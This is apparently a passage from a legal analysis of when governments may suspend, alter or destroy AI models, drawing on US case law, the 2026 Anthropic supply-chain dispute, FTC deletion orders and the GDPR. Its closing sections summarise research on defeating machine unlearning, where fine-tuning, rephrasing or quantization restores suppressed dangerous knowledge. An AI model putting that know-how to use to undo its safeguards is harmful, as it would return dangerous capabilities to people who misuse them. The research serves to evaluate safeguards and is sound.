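The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Usually this means that the government must give notice and listen to objections before it acts. To decide how much more procedure is required, courts apply a test that the Supreme Court set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the harm that delay would cause. In that case, officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his medical file, and he argued that they should have held a hearing first. He lost, largely because medical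 reports are fairly reliable and he could have a full hearing later.

The greater the danger, the stronger the case for acting before a hearing. In the earlier example, which uses invented figures, the model's answers are worth $1 million a day to users, so a three-day suspension costs them $3 million. If a hearing takes three days and the fault does $200,000 of harm a day, waiting costs $600,000, so the hearing should come first. With the possible epidemic, waiting adds $300 million in expected losses, so the government should act first. Judges have long allowed officials to skip the prior hearing in an emergency, though they don't do this arithmetic.

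In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), health inspectors wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry that they believed had rotted. The warehouse company demanded a hearing before they did so. The Supreme Court held that the city could destroy unfit food without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards and recover damages if the inspectors had been wrong.

A shutdown order would resemble the orders in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981). Federal inspectors could stop a coal mine immediately if they found an imminent danger to the public or a threat of serious environmental harm. Mining companies complained that inspectors made mistakes, but the Supreme Court upheld the power because Congress had described the danger in reasonably specific terms and provided quick review. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief and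 get an answer within five days, and the order lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a hearing at or near the mine.

A company can't make good use of a hearing unless it knows the evidence against it. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the Navy used, and in 2012 President Obama ordered it to sell them. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it reply, though the government could keep classified evidence secret. The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the court held that it could still review the procedure.

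In August 2026 the same court applied similar reasoning to Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) requires the government to notify such a company, disclose the unclassified material and accept at least a written reply before it acts, unless it shows a particular need for urgency, for which a general appeal to national security isn't enough. Under that standard, the verbal evidence Anthropic received in June 2026 would not have been enough, unless the rest of the evidence was classified or officials could not safely wait.

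Officials have good reason to withhold the details of an attack from the public, because disclosure may help attackers get past a model's safeguards. But the provider needs those details to repair the fault.

Customers have a much weaker claim to a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government withdrew a nursing home's right to receive federal payments, so many residents would have to move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no constitutional right to a hearing, because the government had acted against the home and affected them only indirectly. A hospital that lost its diagnostic model because of an order against the provider would probably have no such right either.

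### Speech

The First Amendment protects a model's provider or users from a shutdown order only if the order restricts speech. American courts considered a related question in the 1990s, when export rules required a licence to publish encryption programs online. Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules, and a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him 2–1 in 1999. It held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be expression. It also found that the licence requirement was a *prior restraint*, a rule that forbids people to speak without official permission. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges decided it again. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that the government has more room to regulate code because it also makes computers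 do things.

These cases would help a researcher whom the government forbade to publish a training program. They would help less with model weights, because nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument. Users of a hosted model never see its code or weights, so the provider would have to argue that the model's answers are speech.

Courts haven't decided whether a chatbot's words are speech under the First Amendment. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. The federal trial judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat them as speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech.

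The developer's best argument is that it chooses how the model should respond, much as an editor chooses what to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of other people's posts as expression, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether this would hold if the platform left the decisions to an AI. The developer's employees never see most of a model's answers, let alone approve them. A developer that claims the answers as its own speech will also find it harder to deny responsibility when they injure somebody.

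Users seem to have the more promising First Amendment claim, because it doesn't require a court to decide whether a model is a speaker. They write the prompts, often use the answers in their own speech, and have a right to receive information regardless of who or what produces it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, although the foreign governments that sent it had no First Amendment rights.

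Even if an AI system's answers are speech, the government may be able to close the service that produces them. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut a newspaper for publishing scandalous and defamatory articles. The state could punish the articles but couldn't ban future issues because of them. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court allowed New York to close a bookshop for a year because customers used the premises for prostitution. The bookshop had no First Amendment defence because the state was acting against the prostitution rather than the books.

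A provider would compare a shutdown order to the closure of a newspaper over what it printed, which the Supreme Court rejected in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). The government would compare it to the closure of a bookshop where prostitution took place, which the Court allowed in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). The government's comparison fits an AI agent that breaks into computer networks, while the provider's fits a chatbot that criticises the President. A model that explains how to make a biological weapon is harder to classify because the danger lies in the information itself. A court might apply strict scrutiny in that case, but the government could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding standard to a ban on training and advising foreign terrorist organisations and upheld it, even for advice on peaceful activities.

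The closest precedent for shutting a large online service is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to the American market, where it had about 170 million users. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It assumed that the First Amendment applied, but used intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern about China collecting users' data was unrelated to what people said on the app. That test required the law to avoid burdening substantially more speech than necessary, but not to be the mildest effective measure.

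*TikTok* helps the government because the Court let Congress close a service that millions of people used for lawful speech. But Congress had passed a specific law, officials had spent years negotiating alternatives, and ByteDance had 270 days to sell. The Court also stressed that its ruling was narrow. An agency that shut down a model overnight under a general statute would have a weaker record, unless it could prove an emergency.

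### Retaliation

The government may have the power to shut down a model and still act unlawfully if its real motive is to punish the developer for speaking. Two courts examined such a claim in 2026, when the Pentagon cut Anthropic off from military work. That measure limited who could use the company's Claude models and didn't shut them down, but a developer challenging a shutdown would have to prove the same kind of motive.

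American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to put it to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February.

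The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can then defend itself by proving that it would have done the same without the speech, not just that it could have.

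Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The Pentagon said in a memo that the risk had escalated because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. After the designation, a senior Pentagon official told the company that a deal was "very close". Lin also found the measures far too broad for their stated purpose, since they covered agencies with no role in national security.

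On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concerns the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered harm, but found "no causal connection" between the two. In the majority's view, Hegseth had responded to the failure of the contract talks.

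| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Cause of the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | The failed contract talks |
| Hearing beforehand | Required, because the government showed no urgency | Excused, because the matter was urgent |
| Must the company have a bad motive? | Yes, under this statute | No |
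| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation stands |

The different statutes explain part of this disagreement. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling but held that its own statute did not require a bad motive by the company. The statutes don't explain why the two courts reached opposite conclusions about the government's motive. Amodei's statement rejected the contract term and criticised the government's demand at the same time, so the timing fits both explanations. The memo's language and the extra ban on unrelated business fit Lin's explanation better.

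The Pentagon's strongest argument is that a military can't depend on a supplier that may restrict its product at a critical moment. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin's decision gave too little weight to this operational uncertainty. The concern justifies choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but it is a much weaker reason to forbid a contractor to use Claude for work unrelated to the military.

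The dispute also shows how an early hearing could correct a factual mistake. The Pentagon's four-page memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The company had no access to the models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and it could replace a model only with one that the Pentagon had tested and approved. The government dropped the claim in court. Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if asked.

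The D.C. Circuit majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the models and could, in theory, offer updates. It excused the lack of a prior hearing partly because war with Iran began within days of the dispute. Yet the government kept using Claude, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's objection that the Pentagon also required it to keep supplying the model for up to six months. The majority also held that skipping steps required by the statute had done no harm, because an earlier hearing "would not have affected" the decision. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes those words from Anthropic's petition. The majority's reasoning makes a poor general rule because it rewards officials for deciding in advance.

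Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may bar contractors from using Claude in their work for it.

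A developer fighting a civilian shutdown would be in a better position than Anthropic was before the D.C. Circuit. When that court refused to suspend the designation in April, it described the harm as financial and limited to one company, and it didn't want judges to manage military purchasing during a war. A civilian shutdown would also harm the model's users, and the government would be acting as a regulator rather than a customer. Lin had already refused to apply the looser test for government contracts to the measures against Anthropic because they went beyond ending a contract.

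In *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, Tuli (2026) argues that courts must separate genuine security judgments from pretexts. One way to do this is to compare how officials treat similar companies. Rozenshtein noted in June 2026 that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Such a difference in treatment would support a retaliation claim but wouldn't prove it, since officials may have believed that only Anthropic's safeguards had failed.

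### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". A taking can be lawful, and the owner's remedy is money, usually through a claim in the Court of Federal Claims.

A taking is clearest when the government acquires the property for itself. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court required compensation for raisins that growers had to hand over under a price-support program. If officials copied a model's weights for government use, the provider would have a strong claim, especially since the Court has treated trade secrets as property. A shutdown order is different because the provider keeps the weights and servers but is forbidden to use them.

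Two cases from the Second World War show how much it matters whether the government takes over a business or only orders it to close. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the government had taken over a coal mine to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court required it to compensate the owner. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the government had ordered gold mines to close so that workers and equipment could go to more urgent mining. The mines stayed closed for more than two and a half years, but the owners received no compensation because the government had never taken possession of them.

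Courts normally judge restrictions on use by the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). They consider how much value the owner has lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the character of the government's action. An owner who loses all economic value in land usually gets compensation under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), but the Court suggested there that owners of movable property must expect new rules that may make it worthless. A developer that releases a model after Congress has passed a shutdown law would also struggle to argue that the shutdown defeated its expectations.

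The government rarely has to compensate owners for losses caused by safety measures. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia destroy cedar trees, without paying for their value, to save nearby apple orchards from a disease the cedars carried. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), it denied compensation for oil facilities that the US Army had blown up in Manila before the Japanese arrived. Police-power cases such as *Miller* rest on the idea that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers others. Emergency cases such as *Caltex* reflect a fear that officials would hesitate if they had to pay for everything they destroyed.

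A provider could reply that it did nothing wrong. If criminals misuse a model and the government shuts it down to protect everyone, one company bears the cost of a benefit to the whole country. Compensation exists partly to prevent that. In *Lucas*, the Supreme Court also warned that a government can describe almost any restriction as preventing harm, so a court shouldn't accept the description without evidence. Still, owners who argued that they were blameless have usually lost when their property was itself the source of a real danger.

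Forced deletion gives the provider a stronger claim to compensation than suspension does, because the provider permanently loses something that may have cost billions of dollars to make. *Caltex* and the rotten poultry case show that the government can destroy property in an emergency without paying for it. But storing the rotten poultry would not have made it safe. If storing the weights offline would remove the danger as well as deleting them, the government could hardly argue that the emergency required deletion.

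Customers of a suspended AI model would almost certainly get no compensation from the government. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), Omnia had a contract to buy steel cheaply, but lost the benefit of it when the government requisitioned the steel company's entire output. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel, not the contract, and so owed Omnia nothing. A hospital with a contract for access to a suspended model would have no stronger claim.

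### Montana's Right to Compute Act

States can give people more protection against their own officials than the Constitution does. Under Montana's Right to Compute Act, adopted in April 2025, government restrictions on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Computing resources include hardware, software, services and machine learning. Compelling interests under the Act include preventing fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes. The Act also requires a risk-management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure.

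Suppose a Montana agency wanted to suspend a chatbot across the state because a few customers were using it to write fraudulent emails. Under the Act, the agency would have to show why suspending those customers' accounts wouldn't be enough. This requirement resembles the necessity step of the European proportionality test, and it is stricter than the test the Supreme Court used for TikTok. The chatbot's users could rely on the Act without first proving that its answers are speech or that access to it is property.

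Montana's Act can't bind federal agencies, because Article VI of the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. For this reason, the Supreme Court held in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) that Maryland couldn't tax a bank Congress had created. Montana therefore couldn't have kept Fable 5 running for its residents in June 2026. At most, it could have refused to let its officers help enforce the order, since the federal government can't force state officials to enforce federal law. The Act also doesn't bind other states or private providers, and Montana's legislature can override it with another statute.

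### Seventy-two hours or until further notice?

Suppose a federal agency has clear statutory power to suspend dangerous models. It learns that criminals are using a hosted model to break into hospital networks, and it orders the provider to suspend the model for 72 hours. The model earns the provider $1 million a day, and the provider expects to replace it after a year. Now suppose the order instead lasts until further notice.

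The short order would probably satisfy due process if the agency had credible evidence and no time for a hearing. The agency should still call the provider first if it can do so safely, because a call would take an hour and might reveal that the agency had named the wrong model. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a pupil facing a suspension of up to ten days must be told the accusation and have a chance to answer it, though a school may remove a dangerous pupil first and hear the pupil's side afterwards.

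If the order is open-ended, the reason for postponing the hearing soon disappears, because the public is safe from the model while it is off and a hearing no longer delays that protection. The harm from a mistaken order also grows each day. The Constitution sets no exact deadline. *Hodel* involved a 30-day limit, and in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) the Supreme Court accepted a procedure that could leave a suspended bank official waiting about 90 days for a decision. But a model with a commercial life of one year would lose a quarter of it in 90 days, so its provider would have a good argument for a faster decision.

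Duration also affects the speech claim. If the order is meant to prevent break-ins and not to suppress ideas, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny and accept a 72-hour pause while engineers build a filter. Once the filter works, continuing the suspension burdens far more speech than the danger requires. Even a short order would fare worse if officials wanted to suppress the model's answers about politics. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, after court orders had delayed publication for about two weeks.

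An order issued to punish the provider for criticism is unlawful from the start, so its length matters mainly as evidence of motive. An order with an end date and a test for lifting it looks like a response to a danger, but one that continues after the provider has fixed the fault looks more like a punishment.

The takings claim depends most on how long the suspension lasts. A three-day suspension costs the provider $3 million of an expected $365 million, less than 1%, and no court is likely to order compensation for that. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that even a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe wasn't automatically a taking, partly because land recovers its value when a freeze ends. A suspended model may not recover its value. After eight months, the provider in the example would have lost two-thirds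 of its expected revenue, and after a year it would own a model that nobody wanted to buy. A court should therefore measure a suspension against the model's useful life rather than the decades someone may own land. Even then, the provider might lose if the model was still dangerous.

| Limit | 72-hour suspension | Indefinite suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Due process | Probably lawful in a real emergency, with at least a call to the provider if possible | Unlawful without a prompt hearing and access to unclassified evidence |
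| Speech | Probably lawful if aimed at conduct | Harder to defend once a filter would work |
| Retaliation | Unlawful if punishment was the deciding motive | The same, and the lack of an end date may help to prove the motive |
| Property | Almost certainly no compensation | Possible compensation, unless the danger continues |

An agency might try to get the advantages of the short order by renewing it every three days. Ten such orders would keep the model off for a month, and a court should treat them as one. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days under rules that could let the suspension end before the state decided his appeal. The Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing but had to hold one promptly afterward.

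Even a clearly unconstitutional 72-hour order would probably expire before a judge could rule on it, as the June 2026 controls did. To continue its lawsuit, a provider could rely on *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the Supreme Court let a man continue his case after the government removed him from the No Fly List, because officials hadn't shown that they wouldn't put him back on for the same reasons. But that kind of case leads to a ruling about future orders, not damages. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Court also refused to let people sue individual federal officers for damages over retaliation for speech. A provider could therefore recover nothing for the three lost days, even if it proved that the agency had suspended its model out of spite.

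## When may the law require a model to be altered or destroyed?

A company ordered to erase a model's weights, or to change them without keeping a copy, cannot restore the old model if it later wins in court, as it could after a suspension. Such orders also tend to remove lawful functions along with unlawful ones, because every training example slightly adjusts the same weights. If a company built a face-sorting model partly from photos it had no right to use, destroying the model also ends the service for customers who willingly supplied their own pictures.

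American lawyers call an order to delete a model *algorithmic disgorgement*, after the remedy that makes a wrongdoer hand over its profits. The name is slightly misleading, because deleting the model gives the victims nothing.

### The FTC's deletion orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first ordered a company to delete algorithms in 2019. The company, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, had worked with a researcher whose app gave Facebook users a personality quiz. The app told users it would not download identifying information, but it took their Facebook IDs and profile data on 50 to 65 million of their friends. Phillips explains in *Opinion of the Commission* that the researcher trained an algorithm on the quiz answers so that it could also score the friends, who had never taken the quiz. The FTC's *Final Order* gave the company ten days from the order's effective date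 to destroy the data and "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part" from it. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and never answered the FTC's complaint.

The photo-storage company Everalbum agreed to a similar order in 2021. According to EPIC's *FTC Orders Photo App to Delete Algorithms Built on Personal Data* (2021), the company allegedly promised to use face recognition only for people who turned it on, but gave only some users that choice, and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, under which Everalbum admitted no wrongdoing, gave it 90 days to delete every model developed even partly with faces from its app. This went further than the alleged wrong, because it included models trained on the faces of users who had agreed to face recognition. With a user's consent, Everalbum could keep the numerical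 description of that user's face, but not a model trained on it. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) reports that the company had already closed the app and was still operating as Paravision.

In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about a weight-management app for children as young as eight. The Justice Department had accused them of collecting health information without parental consent. They agreed to pay $1.5 million. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes a settlement clause that also required them to destroy any model built "in whole or in part" on the children's data.

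The FTC's 2023 case against Rite Aid was mainly about how the pharmacy chain had used face recognition, which it ran in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, Rite Aid didn't test the system's accuracy beforehand, and thousands of false matches led employees to follow innocent customers, search them or call the police. Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same.

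The law article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* distinguishes deleting a model because it was built with unlawful data from deleting it because its use is harmful, and concludes that regulators and litigants often invoke deletion where it is inappropriate. The distinction affects whether deletion is necessary. A model from which people can extract private photos threatens privacy wherever it runs, but if a shop uses an inaccurate model to accuse customers, banning that use ends the harm. Rite Aid's five-year ban therefore prevented most of the harm, although deletion also stopped the images and algorithms from passing to a buyer during the company's bankruptcy.

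CyberScoop reports that the FTC included similar terms in a 2023 settlement over videos that Amazon's Ring had unlawfully reviewed. The agency has since become more reluctant. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake product reviews. Mondaq's *The FTC Walks Back Its Rytr Enforcement Action* describes a concern that bans based on possible misuse can shut down whole categories of lawful AI functions.

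In March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million user photos to the AI company Clarifai in breach of its own privacy policy. The settlement ordered no deletion. On the same day, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deletion as among "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The FTC hadn't accused Clarifai of anything, but the company certified in April that it had deleted the photos. It also told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. It is unknown whether other companies hold models derived from Clarifai's.

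### Can the FTC still order deletion?

In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court limited section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency ask a court for a permanent injunction. As Crowell & Moring's *The Supreme Court Limits FTC's §13(b) Powers* (2021) explains, the agency can't use that section to obtain restitution or disgorgement. Deleting a model involves no payment, so the ruling doesn't directly forbid it. But the Court reasoned that injunctions address ongoing or future conduct, and a company could argue that destroying a finished model punishes a past wrong. The FTC would answer that each new use of the model continues the wrong. The FTC's argument is stronger for a model that contains private photos than for one that a shop has stopped using.

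*AMG* doesn't affect the orders against Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum, because the FTC issued them itself under its separate power to make companies "cease and desist". Cases about children's data also have a firmer basis, since Congress lets courts impose penalties and order redress for breaches of the children's privacy rule. The Rite Aid order is more open to challenge, because the FTC sought it in federal court as an injunction against unfair practices. But Rite Aid consented to it, as Everalbum and WW had to theirs, so none of these cases produced a contested ruling on the remedy.

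If a company did fight a cease-and-desist order, its best precedent might be *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946). The FTC had told a coat manufacturer to abandon the trade name "Alpacuna", which made some buyers expect vicuña wool. The Supreme Court sent the order back because the agency hadn't properly considered whether a milder change, such as adding an explanation to the name, would be enough. It relied on an earlier ruling that the FTC shouldn't destroy a valuable trade name if a less drastic measure would achieve the same result. A model may be worth far more than a trade name, so the same reasoning would require the FTC to consider retraining or a filter before ordering a model destroyed.

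### Models trained on unlawful data in Europe

Under the GDPR, European authorities can order companies to erase personal data they have processed unlawfully. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, addressed models trained on such data in its Opinion 28/2024. According to the EDPB (2024), an authority may fine the developer, temporarily limit the processing (as Italy did with ChatGPT), or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, but only if that is proportionate. The authority may consider whether retraining would repair the breach, the risk to the people whose data the developer used, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, and what is technically and financially feasible.

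Much depends on whether personal data remains in the model. If it does, and the developer runs the model itself, the authority decides case by case how far the original breach makes the later use unlawful. If a hospital acquires and runs the model instead, it must have made its own appropriate check, which should have covered where the data came from and whether an authority or court had already found a breach.

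If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the original breach doesn't make its operation unlawful. The developer must show that the chance of anyone extracting personal data from the model, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. The authority may still act against the original training, so anonymising the model doesn't guarantee that the developer keeps the benefit of data it used unlawfully.

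The EDPB's list of factors for choosing a measure doesn't mention users who depend on the model. The list isn't exhaustive, so an authority may consider those users, but a hospital that depends on a model would be better protected if the EDPB had told authorities in its opinion to consider them.

### Destruction under copyright law

American courts have long been able to order pirated goods destroyed. Under section 503 of title 17 of the US Code, a court may order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of articles that can reproduce them, such as printing plates. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it invoked this section and asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporated its work.

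Such a claim depends on whether the weights contain a copy of the work or can be used, like a printing plate, to make one. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave models short passages from books and calculated how likely each model was to continue word for word. For about 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% chance of reproducing the next few dozen words exactly. But even the largest models hadn't memorised most of the books in the study, so two authors suing over the same model may get different results.

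Two European courts reached different conclusions within a week about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs, because the model didn't store them. Getty later received permission to appeal. On 11 November a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and that this counted as reproduction. The courts disagreed partly because they were considering different kinds of model, and the Munich court had seen simple prompts produce the lyrics almost unchanged.

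A court that finds a copy in a model's weights doesn't automatically have to order their destruction. The EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights allows destruction, but requires courts to weigh the seriousness of the infringement against the remedy and consider third parties' interests. A court applying it would have to decide whether copying nine songs justifies destroying a model that millions of people use for other things.

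In the United States, Judge William Alsup held in June 2025 that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In a settlement that September, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to alter or destroy its models.

### Four ways to avoid destroying the model

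Suppose a developer trained a medical model on a million documents, including 10,000 patient letters stolen from a clinic. Several hospitals now use the model. A court wants to protect the patients without taking the model away from the hospitals.

The most thorough remedy is *retraining without the data*. Engineers search the training documents for the letters, including duplicates and passages quoted in other documents. They remove what they find and train a new model, from scratch or from a copy saved before the old model saw any of the letters. Then they repeat the safety training and tests and move the hospitals over to the new model, which can't have learned anything from the letters unless the search missed some. For a large model, this may cost many millions of dollars and take months. A developer can reduce the cost by training separate parts of a system on separate batches of data,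 so that only one part needs retraining, but it has to plan this in advance.

With *machine unlearning*, engineers try to get nearly the same result from the existing weights. They prepare a "forget set", here the stolen letters, and a "retain set" of material the model should still know. Ordinary training makes the training text more likely to appear in the model's answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) names two common ways of reversing this. *Gradient ascent* adjusts the weights so that the letters become less likely. *Negative preference optimisation* does the same but weakens the adjustment as the letters become unlikely, which reduces the risk of wrecking the model. Engineers usually keep training on the retain set at the same time and stop when the model no longer reproduces the letters in their tests.

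*Targeted weight editing* changes one association in a model, such as a named patient's diagnosis. In ROME, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, engineers prompt the model for the fact, disrupt its internal calculations, and restore them piece by piece to find the layer where restoration recovers the answer. They then calculate a small change to that layer's weights so that the same prompt produces a different answer. This method is better suited to correcting a single false statement about a person than to removing the contents of 10,000 letters when nobody has listed the facts in them.

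*Output filtering* does not change the model's weights. Here the filter would check each answer against the letters, or against a list of patients' names, and block any match. It may miss a paraphrase, and it doesn't protect patients from anyone who obtains the weights.

### Does the forgotten material come back?

Many methods for making a model forget information seem to suppress answers without removing the knowledge behind them, according to research reviewed in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026). *Rethinking Benign Relearning* notes that people have recovered supposedly forgotten information by rephrasing a question or translating it into another language.

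In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), Jakub Łucki and colleagues took models that had apparently unlearned dangerous knowledge and restored most of their dangerous abilities by training them on ten unrelated examples. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Zora Che and colleagues undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of further training. In a 2023 study, Vaidehi Patil and colleagues tried to delete facts by editing models' weights, using ROME and other methods, but attacks still recovered the facts up to 38% of the time.

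The material can also return without an attacker. Providers often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general usefulness. Before compression, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but after strong compression they had 83%. Rounding the weights had largely erased the small changes that hid the knowledge.

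Ordinary updates carry a similar risk. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* finds that forgotten material returns mainly because new training text has a similar sentence structure, even when its subject is different. A developer that had made a model unlearn the stolen letters could therefore bring some of them back by training it on lawful letters written in the same form.

Unlearning can also damage related knowledge. In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues used a method called RMU on a small language model. Its score on questions relevant to biological weapons fell from about 64% to 31%, close to the 25% it could get by guessing. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58% to 57%. The losses on that test were larger in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the deleted material, so a hospital laboratory would notice damage that a general user might not.

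The damage may also appear only later. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) points out that a model that still performs well on its existing tasks may have become worse at learning new ones. A weight change meant to protect patients could also weaken unrelated safeguards, as other kinds of further training can.

Removing the data before training has given more durable results. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data. Their models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues applied unlearning to a model, then trained a partly scrambled copy of it to imitate the result. In tests on fairly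 small models, this removed the material as durably as full retraining and used 60–80% of the computing power. It would still be very expensive for a very large model.

The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that most existing methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness against one another. A court therefore cannot yet treat a developer's promise to "unlearn" something as a promise to remove it.

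### When only one document in a hundred was unlawful

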